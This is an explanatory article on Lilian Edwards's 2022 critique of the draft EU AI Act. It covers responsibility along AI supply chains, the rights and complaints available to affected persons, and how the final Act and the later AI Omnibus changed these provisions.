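# Lilian Edwards's critique of the EU AI Act proposal: four problems and four solutions

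## The draft AI Act and what Edwards published in 2022

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. A Commission proposal becomes law only if the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, agree on a text. Each prepared its own amendments, and in 2023 their negotiators met with the Commission in closed talks known as trilogues. They reached a political agreement that December and signed the Act in June 2024. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes the Act as the world's first binding regulation of AI across sectors.

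Lilian Edwards had worked on law and AI since 1985 and was Professor of Law, Innovation and Society at Newcastle University when she wrote about the draft. During a part-time secondment in 2021–22, she led the work on the future of global AI regulation at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research institute with an office in Brussels. Her critique appeared in March 2022, while Parliament was still preparing its amendments.

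### A law built on product safety

The Commission took the structure of its draft from the New Legislative Framework, which the EU adopted in 2008 for the safety of products such as toys and machinery. Under that framework, a manufacturer must check a product against legal requirements before selling it, a step known as conformity assessment. A product that passes gets the CE mark and can circulate freely in the EU.

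The draft put the "provider" in the manufacturer's role. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. As Edwards explains in *The EU AI Act* (2022), the provider of a high-risk system first had to meet "essential requirements" for matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. In most cases the provider checked its own compliance. An outside auditor was required only for some biometric systems and for products, such as certain medical devices, where other EU law already required one. Providers could also follow technical standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, in which case they were presumed to comply. Once a system was on the market, national market surveillance authorities could demand its training data and source code, or withdraw it. The heaviest fines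 could reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Only some systems had to go through all this. The draft sorted AI into four classes according to its intended use:

- **Unacceptable risk:** banned outright, for example "social scoring" of citizens' trustworthiness by public authorities.
- **High risk:** allowed on the market only after conformity assessment, for example software that sorts job applicants' CVs.
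- **Limited risk:** subject to duties of transparency, for example chatbots, whose providers had to make sure that people knew they were talking to a machine.
- **Minimal risk:** left to voluntary codes of conduct, for example spam filters.

Edwards points out that the draft Act's risk classes hardly form a scale. Almost all of the regulation applied to one class, and the bans were so narrow that she expected them to have little practical effect.

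The draft's other main role was the "user", a confusing term for the organisation that puts a system to work. Suppose an employer buys an automated hiring system from the company HireVue. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the employer would be the "data controller" and would bear most of the duties. Under the draft, HireVue had to obtain the conformity assessment, and the employer was only the user unless it made a "substantial modification" to the system and so became a provider itself. The draft had no term for the job applicant.

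### Three papers from one institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute published three papers on the draft in the spring of 2022. They overlap and refer to one another, so readers easily confuse them. The first, Edwards's *Expert opinion* (2022), subtitled "Four problems and four solutions", came out on 31 March and contains her argument. On the same day the institute issued its own policy briefing, *People, risk and the unique requirements of AI* (2022), with 18 recommendations that build on hers. The third is the explainer cited above, which Edwards wrote in April and which mostly describes the draft for readers new to it.

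The expert opinion pairs its problems and solutions as follows.

| | Problem in the draft | Proposed solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is neither a product nor a "one-off" service, but a system that many hands deliver dynamically, in different contexts and with different effects on different people. | Rename the "user" the "deployer", and make providers and deployers of general-purpose AI share responsibility for its compliance. |
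| 2 | The people whom AI systems affect have no rights and almost no role. | Give them a say in the design and oversight of systems, and a right to complain to a regulator or an EU ombudsman for AI. |
| 3 | The risk classes are lists without reviewable criteria, and therefore arbitrary. | Set criteria for "high risk" that courts and regulators can examine. |
| 4 | No general assessment of effects on fundamental rights covers all AI systems. | Make providers and deployers assess the effects of their systems on individuals and society, including effects on fundamental rights. |

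The first problem Edwards identified was the draft Act's assumption that one firm finishes an AI system and hands it over, after which little of legal importance happens to it. "AI is not a dishwasher", she wrote, because what a buyer does with a system, and what data it later receives, can matter as much as how its developer built it. She did not argue that the Commission had mistaken a service for a product.

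Edwards welcomed the proposal in principle, since no other legislator had yet tried to regulate AI as a whole with fundamental rights in view. But she thought it implausible that its structure or goal would change, because the Commission and Council had already put so much work into it. She also conceded that legislators might consider a true fundamental rights impact assessment unrealistic at that stage. She argued for one anyway because she was also writing for other countries, which were likely to treat the Act as a model but did not have to adopt a design shaped by the EU's internal market law. She left aside the larger debates over whether one law for all AI is better than separate rules for fields such as health and labour, and whether "AI" means anything more definite than advanced software.

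These limits affect how to judge the paper against the final Act. Edwards correctly predicted that some proposals would fail, and some of her advice was for legislators elsewhere.

### From arguments to amendments

The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing gave Members of Parliament recommendations that were close to the amendments they vote on. Each recommendation ends in an "action", often with the article to change and sometimes with the new text. For example, the institute wrote a complete definition of "deployer" for Article 3(4) to replace "user". It also drafted a definition of "affected persons" and named recognition and remedies for them as its priority.

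The institute's briefing contained perhaps half of what Edwards proposed. It kept her proposals on deployers, the right to complain, the criteria for risk classes and a place for civil society in writing standards, but left out the ombudsman. It asked for regular "impact evaluations" of high-risk systems only, after they go into use, rather than an assessment of fundamental rights beforehand. The briefing referred readers to Edwards on general-purpose AI and promised further work, and it added a good deal of its own, especially on biometrics.

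The timing was also awkward. Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, finalised their draft report on 11 April, according to IAPP's *MEPs finalized draft artificial intelligence proposal*. The institute had published only eleven days earlier. The European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) is dated 3 March, before the institute's publication.

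The draft report still contained several things that Edwards had asked for. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, welcomed new duties for deployers, including a duty to tell people when a high-risk system affects them. EDRi's *The European Parliament must go further to empower people* credits the draft report with giving people ways to complain, though no right to an explanation. In the explanatory statement published with the report (European Parliament, 2022), the two negotiators refused to exempt general-purpose AI and wanted the text to fit better with the GDPR. Given the dates, the overlap is better evidence that these ideas were already circulating in Brussels than that Edwards's paper introduced them.

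If the papers changed minds in Parliament, they more likely did so during the next stage. The committees debated the draft report on 11 May, as Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*, and members had until 18 May to propose amendments. The institute had access in these weeks. Tudorache gave the keynote at an event it held in Brussels in April. Edwards put her case to a policy audience on Euractiv's podcast *The Tech Brief* as Parliament prepared for its first discussion of the draft.

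Meanwhile, the Council circulated a partial rewrite in November 2021, which Edwards's paper addresses, and took comments on a later version until 2 September 2022 (Council of the European Union, 2022). It settled its position that December. In her explainer, Edwards expected the full Parliament to vote in November 2022 and the law to be finished in the first half of 2023. Parliament did not vote until 14 June 2023, according to the database Parltrack, and the law was signed a year later.

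The delay makes it harder to assign credit, because AI advanced in the meantime. The Ada Lovelace Institute revised its recommendations for the trilogues in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), citing the rapid progress of AI, particularly over the previous year. Legislators could also see that progress, so they could have changed the Act without reading Edwards's 2022 legal opinion.

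### Who can claim the changes

The claims that these papers shaped the Act come mainly from the institute and from the Nuffield Foundation, the charity that founded it and provides its core funding. In *The Ada Lovelace Institute in 2022*, the institute's director, Kind (2022), thanked Edwards for "vital input" and wrote that Parliament's latest text directly reflected some of the recommendations. Her examples were new provisions for updating the list of high-risk uses and a duty on the Commission to consult affected groups. But Kind wrote this in December 2022, half a year before Parliament adopted its position, so the text must have been a working version.

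In its *Annual report 2023* (2024), the Nuffield Foundation went further than it had a year earlier, stating that the final Act implemented over half of the 18 recommendations "in some form". It did not list them, and "in some form" is vague. The passage does not mention Edwards, and it dates the institute's campaign for "affected persons" to 2021, before her paper.

The Nuffield Foundation's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists three successes: a new AI Office, rules for general-purpose AI models, and fundamental rights impact assessments by public bodies. The last two are closer to Edwards's paper than to the 18 recommendations, which had postponed the rules for general-purpose models and replaced the impact assessments. However, the passage is weak support for her paper because it wrongly expands GPAI, the usual abbreviation for general-purpose AI, as "Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence",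 which is an international forum.

Official documents would be stronger evidence. The justifications that the European Parliament (2022) printed beside the opening amendments of the draft report deal with drafting, such as splitting one long recital into three, and name no outside adviser. The Nuffield Foundation does mention a Parliament explainer that cites the institute's views on general-purpose AI. The only government text that the Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2022* (2023) describes as referring to Edwards's paper is a British policy statement on AI regulation from 2022. The UK government later proposed a sector-by-sector approach without new legislation, so a citation does not prove that anyone took the advice.

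Other groups made similar claims about the same texts. In May 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties announced that Parliament's draft report had embraced many of its own key amendments, as ICCL (2022) put it. Several organisations had been pushing in the same direction, and most of them had started before Edwards published:

- In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on the draft. They urged legislators to spell out the rights and remedies of people subject to AI systems, and called for a ban on automated recognition of human features in public spaces.
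- Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius published a detailed legal analysis in 2021. Edwards relied on it for the argument that so broad a law might stop member states from regulating AI that the Act itself left almost untouched.
- BEUC, the European consumer organisation, proposed a central technical task force in 2021 to help the national authorities. Edwards took up the idea and suggested that civil society needed such help even more.
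- In November 2021 more than 100 organisations signed an open letter. As Computer Weekly recounts in *EU Act ‘must empower those affected by AI systems to take action’*, they asked for more obligations on the users of high-risk systems and objected that the draft offered neither individual nor collective redress.

The institute's briefing cites the open letter among its influences and thanks reviewers from EDRi and Access Now, two groups active in the same campaign. Edwards also wrote that she was suggesting the word "deployer" "alongside others".

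Parts of the later texts agree with Edwards's proposals, but the record does not show that she caused this. A hundred organisations shared some of her ideas, so the presence of those ideas in the texts is poor evidence for or against her influence. Her proposal for an EU ombudsman for AI would have been a much better test, since even her own institute left it out of the 18 recommendations, but the final Act did not create one.

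## Who answers for an AI system that many parties build and use

The maker of a dishwasher chooses its parts, knows what people will do with it and can test it before it leaves the factory. No one else is as well placed to make it safe, which is why product law relies on the manufacturer. Edwards (2022), in *Regulating AI in Europe*, her expert opinion, accepts this reasoning for dishwashers and toys. She gives four reasons why it breaks down for AI:

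- **AI systems change after release.** New data, new uses and new connections to other software alter how a system behaves, and so alter its risks.
- **Several organisations make them.** Small firms in particular build on services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as they already do with cloud computing.
- **One system can serve many purposes.** The developer of a facial recognition system could sell it to control entry to prisons or to track shoppers for targeted advertising.
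- **A system may be one part of a platform.** Facebook runs algorithms for moderation, recommendations, advertising and search, and some of them may belong to other companies.

As Edwards describes in her explainer, the draft made some provision for change by requiring providers to manage risks over a system's whole life and monitor it once customers were using it. But a provider can manage only the risks it knows about, and the firms that adapt a system and choose its uses have much of that knowledge. Uber, for example, used facial recognition to verify its drivers' identity, and drivers in the UK claimed that it discriminated against workers of colour. The fairness of such a check depends partly on what Uber does when a match fails, which the software's developer does not control. Human oversight raised the same difficulty, because the draft made the provider responsible for it although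 only the organisation using a system can put a competent person in charge of it.

### How a general-purpose system could escape the draft

The definitions of "intended purpose" and "high-risk" made matters worse for general-purpose AI. "Intended purpose" meant the use the provider had in mind, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Apart from products already covered by other safety laws, a system was high-risk only if its intended purpose was on the Act's list. A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 has no single intended purpose, so its provider could sell it without meeting the essential requirements.

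The customer might also avoid being regulated as a provider, because a "substantial modification" had to affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Edwards gives the example of a customer who uses a general-purpose system to turn text into speech, as its provider intended. If this use is not a substantial modification, the customer is not a provider either, and the Act leaves the system completely unregulated.

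In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution and Andrea Renda of the Brussels think tank CEPS took a more generous view of the draft than Edwards did. They understood it to mean that every high-risk system had at least one provider, usually the firm that retrained a general model for a high-risk use, because retraining would probably count as a substantial modification. But they also found that, on a strict reading, a firm that took a system that was not high-risk and sold it unaltered for a high-risk purpose might not become its provider. They doubted that the Commission intended this loophole.

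The gap therefore existed only when nobody altered the system. This was fairly common, since many companies already sold access to their models through an API, an online interface where customers can send inputs and receive outputs but usually can't change the model.

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed to close the gap by replacing "intended purpose" with "reasonably foreseeable purpose". Its briefing gives the example of a pattern-recognition system that could identify cancerous cells or types of pastry. Under the institute's wording, the provider would have to consider both uses, and a customer who used the system for a purpose that wasn't reasonably foreseeable would have made a substantial modification. Edwards instead wanted to change who was responsible.

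### One chain under three sets of rules

Edwards illustrates the problem with a chain of four parties. An academic posts a new model-training algorithm online for free. A start-up uses it to train a model, which it also offers for free. A cloud company builds that model into a paid service. A government department buys the service and uses it to deal with the public, for instance to decide who receives welfare benefits. Only this last step makes the system high-risk. By then the data may have come from suppliers all over the world, and some of the parties have no contract with one another.

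The Council's first answer was Article 52a, which the Slovenian presidency added to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Under it, selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself have brought the system under the Act. But anyone who used one for a regulated purpose, or built it into another system for such a purpose, would have become the provider, "with or without modifying it". The table compares the obligations each party would have had, assuming that the start-up's and the cloud company's systems are general-purpose.

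| Party | Commission's draft (April 2021) | Article 52a (November 2021) | Edwards's proposal (March 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing specified |
| Start-up | Nothing, unless it intends a high-risk use | Nothing, unless it intends a high-risk use | Joint responsibility, and access to training or testing data for the deployer |
| Cloud company | Nothing, unless it intends a high-risk use | Nothing, unless it intends a high-risk use | Joint responsibility, and access to training or testing data for the deployer |
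| Government department | A provider's duties if it substantially modifies the system; otherwise perhaps nothing | All of a provider's duties | Joint responsibility, whether or not it modifies the system |

Edwards was pleased that Article 52a covered the department, but objected that it exempted suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which control the infrastructure, the data and the models. Engler and Renda thought that it only clarified an existing exemption, because a system without an intended purpose had never been high-risk. They seem right about the wording of the draft. Even so, Article 52a would have settled the question in the suppliers' favour and left the department with duties it could not meet. Unless its contract provided for this, the department would almost certainly have no access to the training data and no power to make the cloud company change anything. Engler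 and Renda also note that a customer with only API access cannot examine the model directly, and that thorough testing is expensive because the customer pays by the amount of data it sends.

Edwards took her alternative from data protection law. Under the GDPR, organisations that together decide why and how to process personal data are "joint controllers". Edwards cites the 2018 *Wirtschaftsakademie* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice held a German training company jointly responsible with Facebook for data about visitors to the company's Facebook page, even though the company received only anonymous statistics from Facebook. The court added that joint responsibility need not be equal.

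The judgment also shows a weakness in the model, because the smaller party had to answer for processing it could neither inspect nor control. Joint responsibility alone might therefore have helped the department little, and Edwards's demand for data access was the more important half of her proposal. She did not work out how to divide the remaining duties. She asked for "a much more nuanced appraisal" of who has the legal or practical power to change a system at each stage, and admitted that this was difficult. Legislators would have had to turn that appraisal into rules.

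### The case against duties upstream

Critics of placing duties on upstream suppliers argued that a supplier cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose system, so whoever chooses the use should bear them. Engler and Renda doubted that even a responsible and well-funded provider could document its model for all possible applications, and thought a separate conformity assessment for each foreseeable use might be impossible. The employers' federation BusinessEurope said broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the logic of a risk-based law, and predicted that Europe would lose access to systems that use such AI in high-risk areas.

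Edwards accepted much of the premise, calling it impossible to assess a general-purpose system's risks in the abstract. The disagreement is over what follows from this. Engler and Renda borrow a principle from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, that a duty should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. They add that the party best able to detect a risk may not be the one best able to reduce it. A developer may understand only its model, and the department only the benefits system.

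This is a good argument against making the start-up certify every use of its model, but not against making it describe its training data or report known errors, which it can do without knowing about the department. Engler and Renda wanted suppliers to share such information and keep cooperating after the sale, though they also proposed a voluntary code and would have exempted open-source models. They cite Edwards's paper, but only for the word "deployer".

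A different objection is that product law was a strength of the draft. Meeri Haataja, who runs the AI governance company Saidot, and Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin wanted to apply it to all software. In *The European Parliament's AI Regulation* (2023), they argued that any system which might decide something life-changing needs the same care, whether it runs on a language model or Excel macros. They preferred a fairly light check on many products before sale to heavy action against a few companies afterwards. They also warned that extra duties for AI alone would tempt firms to claim their systems were not AI.

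Their defence is closer to Edwards's position than it first appears. They agreed that the risks of general-purpose AI depend on its application, but they welcomed Parliament's plan to make developers of large models supply documentation to the firms that build on them. They were therefore defending product law with added duties for suppliers. They also expected market pressure to help, since customers would choose the suppliers that made audits easiest. Three years later, in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) reported that downstream firms were still asking their suppliers for clarity about the high-risk rules. Delays to the technical standards had made this problem worse.

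Those standards are a weak point of the product model. A manufacturer can follow a precise standard for a physical hazard, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, found that such standards are difficult to write for discrimination, invasion of privacy and other non-physical harms.

### How upstream duties entered the law

The Council was the first to change its position, when its French presidency proposed on 13 May 2022 to delete Article 52a and add Articles 4a to 4c. The aim, according to the accompanying recital quoted in the think tank Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), was "a fair sharing of responsibilities". Providers of general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses would have to meet requirements on risk management, data governance, documentation, accuracy and cybersecurity, and register their systems in an EU database.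 As Engler and Renda observed, this covered practically every general-purpose system, although the text exempted small and medium-sized companies.

Article 4c exempted a provider from these duties if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses. The exemption did not apply if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse, and a provider that discovered significant misuse had to act against it. The Ada Lovelace Institute still called Article 4c a loophole, arguing that developers could give up responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

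The Council's final position, its general approach of December 2022, kept upstream duties in principle but postponed the details. According to *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, by the technology-law society SCL, a later implementing act was to specify how the requirements would apply, after a consultation and an impact assessment.

ChatGPT cannot have prompted this change, because OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, half a year after the French proposal. The member states' ambassadors had already approved the general approach on 18 November and sent it to ministers without changes (Council of the EU, 2022).

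Edwards's paper may have influenced the French text, which appeared six weeks later, but others had also noticed the problem. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, a commentary on the Slovenian text, pointed out that the text excluded general-purpose systems. In April 2022 Edwards wrote that "some" found Article 52a unsatisfactory and that it was likely to change. The French text also gave each party its own duties instead of making them jointly responsible.

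ChatGPT is a much better explanation for what Parliament did. According to Engler and Renda, Parliament's draft report of April 2022 left the Commission's approach to general-purpose AI essentially unchanged. By June 2023, Parliament had adopted Article 28b, a detailed set of duties for "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. According to Haataja and Bryson, the version that the lead committees adopted that May required developers to manage risks, govern their training data, evaluate their models and give downstream firms extensive documentation. Developers of generative models also had to guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. The Ada Lovelace Institute supported Article 28b in its revised advice, which cites ChatGPT.

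### What the department can demand now

The final Act covers this in Article 25, on responsibilities along the supply chain of high-risk systems, and in a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. If the department buys the cloud company's general-purpose service and uses it to decide on benefits, it has probably changed the system's intended purpose. That change would make it the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1), even if it has not altered the software. This part of Edwards's proposal became law, but the Council had written it into Article 52a before she published.

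Under Article 25(2), the cloud company must cooperate with the department by providing the necessary information, the technical access that the department can reasonably expect, and other assistance. It has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This keeps part of the opt-out in Article 4c. The new opt-out is narrower because it removes only the duty to cooperate, but it has no exception for misuse that the supplier could have expected.

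If the cloud company does not opt out, Article 25(4) also matters. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including models, to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs to comply. The academic is exempt because they released the algorithm under a free and open-source licence.

The start-up's duties depend on its model. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties, such as testing for "systemic" risks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold of 10²³ computing operations for training, so a small start-up's model may well fall outside these rules. A company that adapts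 someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, includes a standard form for documenting a model.

The department and the start-up still have no contract with each other. Schnurr, whose paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, sets out two ways to apply Article 25(4) to such a chain. Every supplier could give information directly to the department, as the wording suggests, but the department may not know who all the suppliers are. Alternatively, each company could collect information from its own supplier and pass it on. Schnurr prefers this because it follows existing contracts, but concedes that Article 25(4) largely leaves open what the companies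 further up the chain owe one another.

He would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. If regulators adopt these proposals, the start-up will owe the department nothing under Article 25(4), and the weakness that Edwards identified in 2022 will remain. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, make such chains even harder to follow. An agent may use a search engine or another online service while running, and the operator of that service may never learn that it has contributed to a high-risk decision.

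The Act also does not give the department the data access that Edwards wanted. Schnurr's list of what a supplier might share includes the type and general content of its data, its quality checks, known gaps and the results of tests for bias. These items describe the data rather than provide access to it, as does the description of training data required by the chapter on general-purpose models. Recital 88 adds that sharing should not compromise suppliers' intellectual property or trade secrets. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could show the most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party instead, but finds no stand-alone legal basis for this in Article 25(4). Market surveillance authorities can obtain the training data, which may help the department after something goes wrong but not when it has to certify the system.

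Enforcement has barely begun, as the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, until December 2027 for uses such as welfare benefits. Until then, the department can get little from the cloud company beyond what their contract provides, and Edwards thought it "highly unlikely" that such contracts would include access to data.

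## Rights and a say for people affected by AI systems

The draft had no term for the people affected by an AI system, so its critics used their own. Edwards often called them "users", although the draft used that word for deployers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing called them "affected persons", meaning anyone "ultimately, directly or indirectly, impacted by the deployment of an AI system". This is wider than the GDPR's "data subject", because a system can harm people without processing data about them, such as residents of a district that police patrol more heavily because of a crime forecast.

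### Where the draft left people out

Edwards found that the draft ignored people affected by AI systems at three stages. Providers did not have to consult anyone whose fundamental rights were at stake before certifying a high-risk system. Edwards expected "unelected industry-dominated technical bodies" to write the technical standards that would set out the details of the essential requirements. People harmed by a system had no right to complain, and the draft relied on deployers to report faults, although they had little incentive to do so.

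Edwards considered the lack of a right to complain the most important of these gaps, because individuals and campaigners do much to drive enforcement of the GDPR. Her examples are targeted advertising and transfers of personal data out of the EU. In the best-known case on transfers, the Austrian law student Max Schrems complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's transfers to the United States. When the authority refused to investigate, Schrems went to court, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, a scheme thousands of companies relied on. The case arose under the GDPR's predecessor, but it shows why a right to complain is much more effective if the complainant can also sue a regulator that does nothing.

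The main argument against new rights is that existing ones are enough. The legislators wrote in Recital 170 of the final Act that EU and national law already provide effective remedies to people harmed by AI systems. This is partly true, since a rejected job applicant can sue for discrimination or complain under the GDPR. But she first has to find out that software ranked her, and the GDPR's special rules on automated decisions apply only if no human took a real part in the decision.

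### Panels, complaints and an ombudsman

Edwards proposed changes at each stage:

- Providers would consult the people and groups most affected by a high-risk system when certifying it, and give "due regard" to their views. The EU AI Board, the committee of national authorities in the draft, might keep a standing panel of representative users, a kind of citizens' jury, to comment on impact assessments.
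- Similar panels, or civil society organisations with better funding and technical support, would take part in writing standards.
- People affected by any AI system, whether or not it was high-risk, could complain to a national regulator or an EU AI Ombudsman. Their complaints would also go back to the system's designers, since the cause of a bias may lie with an upstream supplier.
- Organisations could bring representative actions for the people harmed, as they can under Article 80 of the GDPR.

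The ombudsman was the most original of these ideas. Ombudsmen began by handling complaints about public services, and many countries now have them for consumer disputes too. Edwards's ombudsman would collect complaints from national regulators, look for patterns, publish reports and help civil society prepare representative actions. It could also combine repeated complaints into a "super-complaint" for a regulator or court to treat as a priority. She took this term from British law, which lets designated consumer bodies complain that a market is harming consumers and gives the regulator 90 days to respond. An ombudsman with two hundred complaints about the same product might be able to tell whether it discriminates, which a single rejected applicant rarely can, and could press the matter even if the responsible national authority was failing.

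Edwards acknowledged that data protection authorities were already struggling to enforce the GDPR, and that the new market surveillance authorities might lack resources or come under industry's influence. She wanted consultation through social media only as an addition to traditional routes, because it would invite trolling and favour privileged voices. Civil society groups could speak for people who would otherwise go unheard, but they were short of money and technical staff. She also warned that individual rights mostly help the people best able to use them.

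She did not explain how one panel could comment on what might be thousands of assessments, or what would happen if a provider went ahead despite the panel's objections. In its 2023 advice, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a more manageable task for the panel. It would be a permanent part of an advisory forum and consider questions for society as a whole, such as the release of large models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already taken part in similar "alignment assemblies", but the institute wanted regulators to oversee such exercises.

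### What the legislators kept

Parliament's June 2023 position included much of what the institute had asked for. The final Act kept most of the new rights but weakened some.

| | 2021 draft | Parliament, June 2023 | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation using a system | "User" | "Deployer" | "Deployer" (Article 3(4)) |
| Person on the receiving end | No term | "Affected person", with a definition | "Affected person", without a definition |
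| Notice that a high-risk system is in use | None | From the deployer | From the deployer (Article 26(11)) |
| Explanation of a decision | None | From the deployer | From the deployer (Article 86) |
| Complaint to a regulator | None | By affected persons | By anyone with grounds to suspect a breach (Article 85) |
| Court action against an unresponsive regulator | None | After three months | None in the Act |
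| Representative action | None | For consumers | For consumers (Article 110) |
| Seat for civil society on an advisory body | None | Yes | Yes (Article 67) |

The final Act calls the draft's "user" a "deployer", but the definition changed little in substance. Article 3(4) still covers whoever is "using an AI system under its authority".

The right to complain became broader but weaker. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Decoded* that complainants need no specific interest in the matter, so people can report a system that has never affected them. But Parliament had wanted affected persons to be able to go to court if the authority did not handle their complaint or report on its progress within three months, according to the law firm bpv Grigorescu in *New amendments to the proposal for a regulation on artificial intelligence*. Under Article 85, the authority only has to take complaints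 into account in its surveillance work. Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* that it does not have to decide on them, and advise civil society to press for at least some feedback to complainants. Someone in Schrems's position would find it much harder to take the regulator to court.

In Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a coalition of rights groups also objected that public interest organisations could not lodge complaints. This seems mistaken, because Article 85 allows complaints from any "legal person", which includes organisations. But the coalition was right that the Act, unlike the GDPR, gives individuals no right to have an organisation represent them. The coalition also regretted that negotiators had removed a duty to involve affected people in fundamental rights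 impact assessments.

Article 85 formally meets Edwards's demand for a right to complain about any AI system, but a complaint has to concern a breach of the Act, which imposes few duties outside the high-risk class. Article 110 lets consumer organisations enforce the Act through collective lawsuits (representative actions). Iwańska and colleagues expect this to help mainly with credit scoring, insurance premiums and general-purpose AI in the private sector. It does not help people in their dealings with the police or a welfare office.

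The right to an explanation, which Edwards had not proposed, may prove the most useful of the new rights. Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Parliament's version also covered harm to "socio-economic well-being" and required an explanation of the input data. The final right still goes further than the GDPR in one respect. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025) explains that it covers decisions a human makes with the help of an AI system, as well as fully automated ones.

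Iwańska and colleagues credit civil society as a whole with winning these remedies. Edwards's more distinctive ideas, the ombudsman, super-complaints and citizens' jury, are not among them. The closest equivalent to a central complaints office came with the AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It put the Commission's AI Office in charge of certain systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and allowed the Office to act on complaints about them. However, the Office enforces the rules and does not advocate for complainants. It must tell a national authority within four months whether it will act on a request, but it has no deadline for answering a member of the public.

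### A seat at the table for standards

Article 67 requires the Commission to appoint an advisory forum with members from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. Members must have recognised expertise in AI, so the forum differs from a panel of ordinary users. It advises the Commission and the AI Board, which do not have to follow its advice.

Civil society has more at stake in the technical standards, because systems that meet them are presumed to comply with the Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that standards bodies lack the expertise and legitimacy to decide questions of fundamental rights. For example, a standard for hiring software might have to specify how large a gap between men's and women's success rates is acceptable, which is a political question even though engineers can measure the gap.

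Parliament wanted balanced representation of interests in standard-setting, and wanted to require the Commission to consult the advisory forum when it requests standards. Article 40 of the final Act contains versions of both, but it did not change who votes. The Commission requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC in 2023, and the national standards bodies vote on the drafts. The consumer organisation ANEC and the European Trade Union Confederation have taken part in the committee's work, but such organisations can only comment, so civil society has not had much power over the result.

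Participation also takes money and technical skill. In their report for the European AI & Society Fund, Iwańska and colleagues asked charitable funders to pay for coordination among the groups working on standards and to support civil society members of the advisory forum.

### What a rejected applicant can do

Suppose an employer's software ranks an applicant's CV so low that no recruiter opens it. Under the 2021 draft, the authorities could have investigated the software, but the applicant would have had no right to learn about it, receive an explanation or complain.

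Under Edwards's scheme, representatives of job applicants could have commented before the software went on sale. The applicant could have complained to a regulator or the ombudsman, who might have found the same pattern in other countries and helped an organisation sue. But Edwards's list of solutions did not include a duty to tell the applicant about the software, and she might never have thought of complaining if nobody told her. The institute filled this gap in its briefing by asking for transparency towards affected people for all high-risk systems.

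In December 2026 the applicant can use fewer rights than the Act appears to give her. The AI Omnibus postponed the employer's duty to inform her until 2 December 2027. It also required the Commission to write guidelines on deployers' duties. These may help, because Iwańska and colleagues found in 2024 that no guidance on informing people was planned. The Omnibus did not postpone the rights to complain and to receive an explanation, or the provision on representative actions. The two rights have applied since 2 August 2026 and the provision since 27 July.

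A job applicant ranked by software probably has no enforceable right to an explanation yet. Article 86 covers high-risk systems on the Act's list, which includes recruitment software, but the Omnibus postponed the rule that classes the listed systems as high-risk. She could argue that Article 86 still applies because the list itself is already law, but Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. It exempts the operators of high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply, unless the design later changes significantly. The exemption covers every CV-ranking system now in use, and even new copies of the same product sold after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, which would eventually help applicants for government jobs.

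She can complain to the market surveillance authority, but only about rules that already apply. If the employer had also used software to judge her emotions in a video interview, she might be able to invoke the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace. She cannot yet complain that the provider broke the Act's rules on training data. She is also unlikely to benefit from a representative action, because she was applying for a job, not acting as a consumer.

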